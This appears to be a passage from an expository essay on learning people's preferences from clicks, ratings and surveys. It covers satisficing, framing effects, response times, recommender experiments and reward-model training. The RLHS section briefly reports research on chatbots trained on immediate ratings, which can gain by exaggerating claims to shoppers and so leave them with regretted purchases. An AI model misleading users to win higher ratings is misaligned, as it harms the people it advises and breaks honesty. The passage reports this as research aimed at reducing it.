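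Such choices take time and effort. Few people would want to decide on each of a program's hundreds of settings, and someone who opens a feed to relax may not want to compare posts in pairs. Goldin therefore suggests presenting choices this way to a random sample of users and using the results to design the ordinary presentation for everyone else. Only the sampled users then have to make the extra effort, and the others benefit if their tastes are similar.

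Confirming that a frame is revelatory is hard because removing a visible default can leave a hidden one, such as a preference for whatever seems closest to what the person already has. When two answers appear side by side, one still has to be on the left. A developer can at least check whether position affects choices by randomly swapping the sides and counting how many people pick the same side regardless of which answer is there.

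### People who choose the same way in either order

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to use such a count. Suppose a developer shows answers A and B to a large group of people, one after the other in random order. Of those who see A first, 70% choose it, compared with 40% of those who see it second.

If the order only ever attracts people to the answer that comes first, anyone who picks A when it is second would also pick it when it is first. So 40% of people always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who reject A when it is first always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the order. Among those who choose consistently, the share who prefer A is

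40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

Each user has to choose only once, so the method places very little burden on users. The developer learns how many users are consistent and what they prefer, but not which users they are. Applying Bernheim and Rangel's relation P*, by contrast, requires knowing what the same person would choose in both orders.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The order doesn't affect which answer is better for a person.
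- The people who see A first are similar to those who see it second. Random assignment ensures this in a large group.
- People who would choose the same answer in both orders prefer that answer.
- The order pulls everyone the same way, so nobody chooses A only when it comes second.

If some people choose whichever answer comes second, the method wrongly counts half of them as always choosing A and half as always choosing B. That pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the true share of consistent choosers who prefer A would be at least 57%.

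Together the assumptions address the premise about presentation, but a bias unrelated to order can make the third one false. If a flattering answer tempts people wherever it appears, they will choose it consistently, and the method will count it as their preference.

Satisficers with a fixed standard and perfect recall meet the third assumption. If such a person chooses A whichever answer comes first, then either only A is good enough, or neither is and she picks A because it is better. But a satisficer who can't go back violates the fourth assumption when neither answer is good enough, because she ends up with the last one she saw and so chooses A only when it comes second.

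### The people who follow the order

Among satisficers with a fixed standard, the 30% who follow the order are exactly those who find both answers good enough. The other 70% don't necessarily share their tastes. Suppose A is a brief answer and B is a detailed one. People who want something quick reject B, and people who need the details reject A. Those who accept either may have the patience for a detailed answer and get more out of it. If 80% of those who follow the order prefer B, then 54% of all users prefer B, although 57% of consistent choosers prefer A.

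Without an assumption about this group, the data show only that between 40% and 70% of all users prefer A. If some people might choose whichever answer comes second, the range widens to between 10% and 100%.

Goldin and Reck recognize that consistency and preference may be related. In one of their models, a person makes the effort to choose actively only if she has enough to gain, so the people who follow the order lose little by doing so. We can't assume the same of satisficers, who stop without knowing what they are missing. A satisficer may find both answers good enough even if B is far better for her.

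This matters because the order changes only the choices of the people who follow it. Goldin criticizes a common rule for designing choices, which is to pick the presentation that the fewest people override. In the example, 30% go against the order when A is first and 40% when B is first, so the rule would put A first. But everyone who overrides the order is a consistent chooser, so the rule would put A first even if everyone affected by the order preferred B.

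Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join.

Estimating what inconsistent employees preferred required stronger assumptions. Groups of employees who were less consistent also tended to be less keen on joining. If inconsistent employees had the same preferences as consistent ones of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71% of them preferred to join. If they instead followed the default when they had little at stake, the estimate was 56%. Both figures are above half, but the enrollment data couldn't show which assumption was right.

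### Raising the standard

A developer can learn more about people who follow the order by getting some of them to stop following it. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing preferences a "decision quality instrument". Their examples include time pressure and having people memorize a ten-digit number while they choose. Both make people less careful, so the comparison group chooses better. Extra time or a reward for careful choices might also work.

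Suppose the developer randomly gives half of the raters more time, with these invented results:

| | Chooses A when first | Chooses A when second | Always A | Always B | Follows order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time | 70% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| More time | 55% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

With more time, another 20% of users choose consistently. The share who consistently choose A rises by 5 percentage points and the share who consistently choose B rises by 15, so only 25% of the newly consistent users prefer A, compared with 57% of those who were already consistent. The developer would have been wrong to assume that the two groups had similar tastes. The possible range for the share of all users who prefer A narrows from 40–70% to 45–55%.

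Giving satisficers more time can separate two good-enough options only if it raises their standard far enough to exclude at least one of them. The same condition applies when the standard varies on its own.

In Caplin and colleagues' experiments with sums, students missed the best prize more often with a time limit and weaker incentives, which suggests that both affect when people stop searching. But the researchers did not test whether changing these conditions could reveal a ranking of posts or answers.

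Making the surrounding posts better might raise a user's standard too. In the Google experiment, students clicked less relevant results when the order of the results was reversed. The results they clicked had an average rank of 3.27 according to the judges, compared with 2.67 in the other versions. The poor results at the top may have lowered their standards, but a student with a fixed standard would also click worse results on a reversed page, because the first acceptable result she met would tend to be barely acceptable.

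The method assumes that the extra time or reward makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change which option is better for anyone. Higher stakes can easily violate the second assumption. For example, an app might get a user to choose more carefully by telling her that tonight's film will determine her recommendations for a month. She may then pick a film that represents her tastes well, even if she would rather watch something silly tonight.

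Extra time takes effort from the raters, and time pressure makes some people choose worse. The results also describe groups, so they can help a company decide which of two answers to show everyone first, but they don't show which answer a particular user prefers.

### Response times

Recording how long people take to choose can help check the premise that they took the option they ranked highest. When someone's choices vary, the option she chooses more often may not be the one she prefers overall. Suppose she picks a in 60% of cases, when it seems better by 1 point, and c in the other 40%, when it seems better by 4 points. On average, c is ahead by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point.

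Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show how response times can expose such a case. Psychologists have long found that people take longer to choose between options that are close in value. If the occasional picks of c reflect a large advantage, they should therefore be fast. Write p for the share of times she picks c, F_c(t) for the share of those picks she makes within t seconds, and F_a(t) for the same share of her picks of a. Then c is at least as good as a if

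p × F_c(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_a(t), for every t.

In words, c must have been picked at least as many times as a by every point in time. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a particular shape for the random errors. This result needs no assumption about their shape, but it does require that a larger difference in value always leads to a faster choice.

Satisficing can break that requirement. Suppose the app always lists post a first and the user's standard varies, so that in 100 sessions she opens a 60 times and c 20 times. She opens a after reading one post and c only after reading two. Her choices of a are therefore more frequent and faster, so the test ranks a above c. But c is better, as shown by the 20 sessions in which she skipped a and opened c.

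Shuffling fixes this case, but not the case where both posts are always good enough. She then opens whichever post comes first, so she opens each one half of the time. If a is shorter, she finishes reading it sooner, and the test ranks a above c because of its length. The same could happen with a short AI answer and a long one.

Timing a different decision might work better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if random errors are symmetric, response times can rank two options that a person never compares directly. If she chooses z over y quickly but z over x slowly, then x is closer to z in value, so she prefers x to y. A satisficer compares each post with her standard. If judging a post takes longer the closer it is to the standard, she should accept c faster than a, because c exceeds the standard by more. Response times could then rank two posts that she always accepts. This use extends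 their result to a decision they did not study, and it would work only if both posts took about the same time to read.

Researchers have begun to use response times to train models. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong, so they help less with near-ties. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds them into the error that a reward model minimizes in training, so that the model can learn from fewer comparisons.

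*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict a bigger gap between the two answers' rewards when the choice was faster. Comparing each annotator only with herself avoids mistaking a fast worker for one with strong preferences. In simulations, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard Bradley-Terry model. The evidence from real comparisons of AI answers is less encouraging.

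The simulated choices came from models in which choices between close options take longer. In MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because annotators also had to explain and categorize their choices, which made the recorded times longer. Satisficing might also have contributed, since a rater who stops after one answer chooses quickly even without a strong preference, but the study didn't test this.

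Agreement among annotators worked better. Four people had judged each pair, and treating their agreement as a sign of a strong preference raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. This method also matched the standard model's performance with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Because satisficing can also produce agreement, a developer who relies on agreement should vary the order of the answers between annotators. The method also discards ties, although an annotator who reads both answers and calls them equal gives better evidence of a tie than one who never reads the second.

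### The value of better recommendations

Companies can also randomize recommendations to measure how they affect what people do. Some researchers use the results to estimate how much the recommendations are worth.

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report a 60-day experiment with 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, while the other got every improvement the company made during the experiment. By the end, the second group had watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles, and watched something on 0.21% more days.

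These gains are small because the experiment compared a mature system with a slightly newer one. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate by Zielnicki and colleagues that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce days with viewing by 4%.

Hours, titles and days measure consumption, so to get closer to quality, Aridor and colleagues also looked at whether people kept watching and gave a thumbs-up. Subscribers with the newer recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if a title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But both fell slightly as a share of the titles played. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play some extra titles they liked less than their usual choices. After allowing for this, the researchers couldn't tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches.

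The paper treats extra viewing as a sign that the new recommendations served people better, since viewers could have watched nothing. But in its own model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal. Suppose a film is worth 1 point less to a subscriber than going to bed, and the recommendation adds 2 points. She watches the film, and her viewing hours rise whatever the bonus represents. She is better off if it represents search effort she saved, but worse off if it represents only the pull of a prominent picture on the homepage.

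Satisficing makes the first interpretation fairly plausible. A better recommender can put a good-enough film near the top, so that people find something to watch before they give up. Plays per visit did rise, by 0.47%. Finding something to watch instead of giving up would benefit people, but the increase doesn't show that they watched the best film for them, or even a better one than before.

Ursu's estimate of the dollar value of a better hotel ranking on Expedia depends on the assumption that people search optimally. The Netflix experiment shows without this assumption that better recommendations increase viewing, but estimating how much subscribers gained would require a similar one.

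## Asking people for considered judgments

A company could ask the user with four posts to read both a and c and say which was better for her. Her clicks can't show this, because she stops at whichever comes first. The company could also ask whether she would endorse the ranking she acted on, a premise that her clicks leave open. But answering a question is behavior too, and she may do it without much thought. The way the company asks can also change what she says.

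### Surveys on single items

The simplest design is a survey question asking whether an item was worth the user's time, which large platforms already use to help rank posts. In the Twitter audit, questions of this kind showed that people didn't much want the political tweets the engagement-based ranking chose for them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) still list non-behavioral feedback among the field's open problems in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

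A satisficer's answers depend a lot on the form of the question. Suppose post a is worth 6 to her and post c is worth 8, and she thinks anything above 5 is worth her time. If the company asks for a yes or a no, she says yes to both, and the model learns the same tie it learned from her clicks. A ten-point scale could separate the two posts, and so could asking her to compare them directly. The company must also ask about posts she wouldn't have reached by herself, because she may never get to rate c if it asks only about posts she opened.

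### Using a rare button to interpret common actions

Companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses one rare but explicit signal, called an anchor, to estimate what common actions reveal about value. The anchor was Twitter's "See less often" button on notifications about tweets. The paper treats each notification as either valued or not valued, and assumes that users never press the button on a notification they value.

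Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose users press the button on 0.5% of all notifications, and the developer assumes that they don't value half of them. All the presses fall on that half, so users press the button on 1% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.35% of the notifications they clicked, then they didn't value 35% of those, and a click implies a 65% chance of value. In general,

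P(valued | action) = 1 − P(button | action) / P(button | action, not valued)

The denominator is difficult because people who click on a notification may be more likely to press the button afterwards. Twitter users often clicked before pressing it, probably to find out what the tweet was about. Milli and colleagues allowed for this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which actions affect which others. They also compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, assuming that none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones had value.

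They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table gives the estimated chance that a user valued a notification after each action, with and without the link from clicking or opening to the button.

| Action | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
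| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Without the link, most actions appeared to lower the chance of value below the starting assumption of 0.5. The researchers preferred the version with the link because its results matched what they expected, which is fairly weak support. They proposed comparing the estimates with survey answers and checking whether more users complain or leave when the estimates guide recommendations, but reported neither test.

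In training, the estimated chance that the user values an item would replace the weighted sum of actions as the target. A company could then learn from people who never press "See less often", but the button only marks failures. If a and c are both good enough, the user values both in this yes-or-no sense, and the estimate doesn't show which is better. The model would also overrate a tempting clip if people enjoy it too much at the time to press the button.

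### Ideals and stated priorities

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked people about their ideals instead of about single items. They built recommenders that personalized suggestions in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or what she would ideally want. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, the version based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. A company could train a feed this way by using answers about ideals as labels instead of clicks.

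The drop in clicks fits temptation better than satisficing. A satisficer should click on a better post at least as readily as on a mediocre one, whereas a tempted person may skip what she ideally wants. But the benefits were self-reported too, so someone who likes to think of herself as a serious reader might overstate both her ideals and her pleasure in following them.

People often describe what they want from an assistant in general terms, such as being factual or creative. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how these stated ideals relate to how people score actual answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowdworkers first rated how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them. The crowdworkers then held conversations in which up to four models answered their opening prompt, and they scored each answer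 from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

The scores depended heavily on features that the survey did not ask about. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest difference for any feature. Answers with more lists and headings also scored higher, and answers with more refusal language scored lower.

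Whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. They first measured them from the text itself, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. By that measure, people who gave a quality a priority one standard deviation higher rewarded it by only 0.08 points more on average, which could be chance. The figure rose to 0.93 points when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of the model that had written the answer. People who put factuality first, for example, tended to favor models that other people found factual. A gap between what people say and what they reward may therefore come partly from a poor measure of what they meant.

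Concrete requests revealed more about specific features. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave more. But this information did little to help predict individual choices. A shared model, which ignored differences between people, ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding her written requests from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the shared model with a stronger one raised it by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, so there was little data on each person.

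For training, this suggests asking "Do you want shorter answers?" instead of "How important is helpfulness?", and giving the reward model the user's reply as an input. We can't tell from the study whether the ratings or the priorities are closer to people's welfare. Longer answers may be more useful, or they may just look thorough to someone who skims. Participants perceived them as more factual, but Chen and colleagues didn't independently check the answers' accuracy.

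### Ratings after the outcome

When someone rates advice immediately, she is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore ask for the rating after the outcome. In their main example, a shopper who wants an 8K television asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. She decides whether to buy, finds out whether her television is 8K, and then rates the chatbot.

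Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can hurt people, so the researchers used simulated outcomes instead. A language model played the shopper, made a decision, saw a simulated outcome and then picked the better of two conversations. The researchers used these picks to train the chatbot, either through a reward model or by direct preference optimization. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

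The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained with each kind of feedback:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The evidence for hindsight is unusually good because the task has an objective measure of success. The shopper's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid.

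This kind of hindsight reveals whether a purchase falls below a satisficer's standard, but she also needs to see the options she passed over. Suppose she pays $900 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $600. Her utility is 0.67 by the same formula, but buyers in the experiment learned only whether their purchase met the requirement. She would learn that it did and might give the chatbot the highest rating. Liang and colleagues trained another version with complete hindsight information but did not test it on people.

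### Showing people their inconsistent choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people decide which of their own choices were mistakes. They offered participants six rules of consistent choice, illustrated with colored circles. One rule, the consistency condition for revealed preference, was that removing options a person didn't pick must not change her pick. Participants could let a rule make the relevant choices for them, and about 85% wanted this. Participants then chose among lotteries and often broke the rules they had accepted.

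The researchers showed participants the rule next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict as it was.

Participants may have thought that the experimenters wanted them to follow rules. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, and people accepted these reversed rules only about 10% of the time. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) still cautions that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching".

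Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data rule by rule. People were clearly more likely to revise their choices towards the rule than towards its reverse for only two of the six rules, the consistency condition and transitivity, which forbids circular rankings. They also ran a new online experiment on the consistency condition with 451 people. Participants who had broken a rule they accepted revised 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. So some people treat these violations as mistakes, but most of the conflicts remained.

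A developer could train on the revised choices instead of the originals and leave out the conflicts that people didn't resolve. For the user with four posts, however, the method works only if the company varies the order. Her choices from alphabetical lists never conflict, so the company would have no conflict to show her. If she also sees a reversed list, the company can point out that she opened post a from one list and post c from the other, let her read both posts, and ask which choice she stands by.

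Nielsen and Rehbeck note that researchers could use their method to study other decision procedures, which might include satisficing. For example, a company could let a user choose between opening the first post that meets her standard and waiting while it searches for a better one. Her choice would be evidence about whether she endorses satisficing, if she knew roughly what she was missing.

### Talking about values

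In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to know people's reasons because, they argue, preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leave out why a person holds them. Some researchers try to correct for this by counting only informed preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as "full information", and preferences can't settle that. The same objection applies to endorsement, because someone has to decide what counts as being informed and having reflected.

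One proposal uses "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured form, including how one value supports another. An assistant asked about health might learn that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. Developers could then score answers by how well they serve such values. The proposal describes this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

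Groups can also deliberate about values. Stray and colleagues describe an exercise with about 40 people from member organizations of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Each person chose a type of recommender and rated how important various values were for it. They then discussed the values in small groups, and the researchers revised their list of values and the definitions.

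An exercise like this can give designers a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't rank posts. Two people can agree that well-being matters and disagree about whether a celebrity clip contributes to it. The interview-based feeds described earlier come closer to what is needed for training, because people compared the resulting feed with a baseline. But they were judging the posts the feed contained, which doesn't show whether a better post was missing.

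### When choosing affects how people feel

Another approach is to ask people how their choices make them feel. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that choices alone can't measure welfare if the act of choosing affects it. In one example, a woman must divide money between herself and a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she would feel guilty taking it herself, so she always splits it equally. Letting her delegate the decision wouldn't reveal this preference, because she would feel just as guilty about delegating.

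Write U(X, x) for her welfare when she picks x from the menu X, and let W(X) be any number that depends only on the menu. Now replace U with

U(X, x) + W(X)

Every option on a given menu gains the same amount, so she makes the same choices. Her choices therefore can't show whether she is better off with one menu or another.

A user may feel guilt or relief about the act of choosing, even when she chooses between menus rather than from one. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky prove that adding more levels of choice doesn't solve this problem. To learn how the user values the outcomes themselves, an analyst must assume that choosing at some level doesn't affect the user's welfare, and the analyst can't test that assumption with the user's choices.

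In their experiment, 2,800 online participants divided small sums with a partner. In a typical choice, the participant could take $2 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. In some rounds a computer made the decision. In others, participants could take a fixed payment and avoid the choice, and the partner would never know about it. After each round they rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, senses of fairness and unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each feeling, then used those weights to value every situation in dollars.

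People were better off when the computer chose a division of money than when they chose the same division themselves, and the difference was larger for selfish divisions. Inferring welfare from their own choices therefore overstated how much they gained from a fairer division. The payments people accepted to avoid the choice were also misleading, typically understating the benefit of having the chance to share.

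Reports of happiness and satisfaction were not enough either, because the other feelings still helped predict what people chose. The researchers use an example to show how the choice of word can determine the weight a person gives each feeling. A man's comfort is 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher is better. If "happiness" makes him think mostly of food, he may answer 4, and if "satisfaction" makes him think mostly of energy, he may answer 5.

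The experience of choosing matters for feeds because scrolling through a long list can be tiring, and choosing a silly clip can make people feel guilty. It also affects how we interpret people's willingness to pay for a tool that limits their phone use, since setting a limit yourself may feel different from having one imposed.

A company could ask some users how posts made them feel, estimate weights from their choices, and train a model to predict the weighted total. But satisficing could distort the weights. Participants in the experiment saw both divisions of money, whereas a user who opens post a without reading post c hasn't compared how the two would make her feel. The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, which the researchers acknowledge is contentious. A mother might want to read about the plans to close her daughter's school even if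 doing so only makes her miserable.

### People also satisfice when they answer

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea of satisficing to surveys. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search her memory, form a judgment and match that judgment to one of the available answers. Krosnick argued that people often do some of these steps carelessly or skip them, especially when the question is hard or they have little ability or motivation to answer it. They may take the first reasonable answer, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give every item the same rating.

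Blatant satisficing seems uncommon among paid online participants. In PRISM, 33 of the 1,396 people rated all seven qualities equally important, and some of them may have meant it. In the money-dividing experiment, only 24 of 2,800 people answered a question they had been told to leave blank.

The replication by Bayle and colleagues is more worrying. Online, 78% of participants accepted the consistency rule and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% accepted both. In the original laboratory experiment, only 12% accepted the reverse. Some online participants may have misunderstood the rules, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result. The researchers could not have detected these contradictory answers without asking about the reverse rule.

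Paid annotators who compare AI answers have similar incentives. If they earn a fixed amount per comparison, they earn more per hour by judging quickly. A long answer with tidy headings is easy to approve without checking. PRISM's crowdworkers preferred longer answers and answers with lists, though this doesn't prove that they skimmed.

Users of chatbots have even less reason to make an effort. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which only 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi found far more feedback when they labelled chat logs by hand, but even frequent feedback may be too vague to be useful.

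Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, involving common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Someone who can't check whether an answer is right can't give useful feedback on it, however hard she tries, so low effort is not the only problem. The researchers built an interface that addresses these barriers and compared it with ChatGPT's in a test with 20 people. Participants gave more and better feedback with the new interface. That is encouraging, but the test was small and doesn't show that models trained on the feedback would serve people better.

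### When a judgment should overrule a click

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ask what evidence justifies setting a choice aside. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the person's information and aims but reasoned perfectly would choose differently. They want a high standard of proof, because wrongly overruling a good choice is worse than missing a bad one.

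They tested three kinds of evidence in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Checking whether people understood the key facts was informative, but it missed a substantial share of the objectively improvable choices. Low confidence was a poor guide, because people often felt unsure about how a gamble would turn out or found two options almost equally good. Looking for the same pattern of choices in a similar task with a right answer was also unreliable, partly because some people thought the second task involved risk too.

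A user who says she isn't sure she picked the best post has therefore given the company little reason to overrule her. The following would be better evidence that her later judgment deserves more trust than her click:

- She has learned something relevant since she clicked, such as what c contains.
- She gives the same answer on another day, with different wording and with the posts in the other order.
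- When she sees her click and her answer side by side, without a hint about which to prefer, she keeps the answer.
- In tasks with a known right answer, the same kind of question finds it more often than people's choices do.

The television experiment comes closest to the last of these tests. When people rated the chatbots after the outcome, they favored the one that also did better on the objective measure. Immediate ratings hardly differed between the two chatbots.

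There are also good reasons to trust clicks. A user experiences the results of her clicks, but she can give a survey answer that flatters her without any consequence. When she clicks on a post in the evening, she knows how tired she is, and she may ignore that when she judges the choice later. Nearly all users click, but those who answer surveys may be unusual. Also, a company that can overrule clicks with survey answers writes the survey questions itself, and may word them to get the answers it wants.

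These arguments are strongest when the judgment conflicts with an informed choice. If a woman saw both the celebrity clip and the school report and chose the clip, the company should hesitate to hide it just because she later says the report was better. The arguments are much weaker for the user who opened a without reaching c. Her click shows that a was good enough, which is consistent with her later judgment that c is better, so the company can put c first without overruling her.

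This is true even if stopping at *a* was a sensible shortcut, because someone who decides for many people at once may still be able to do better, as Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues point out.
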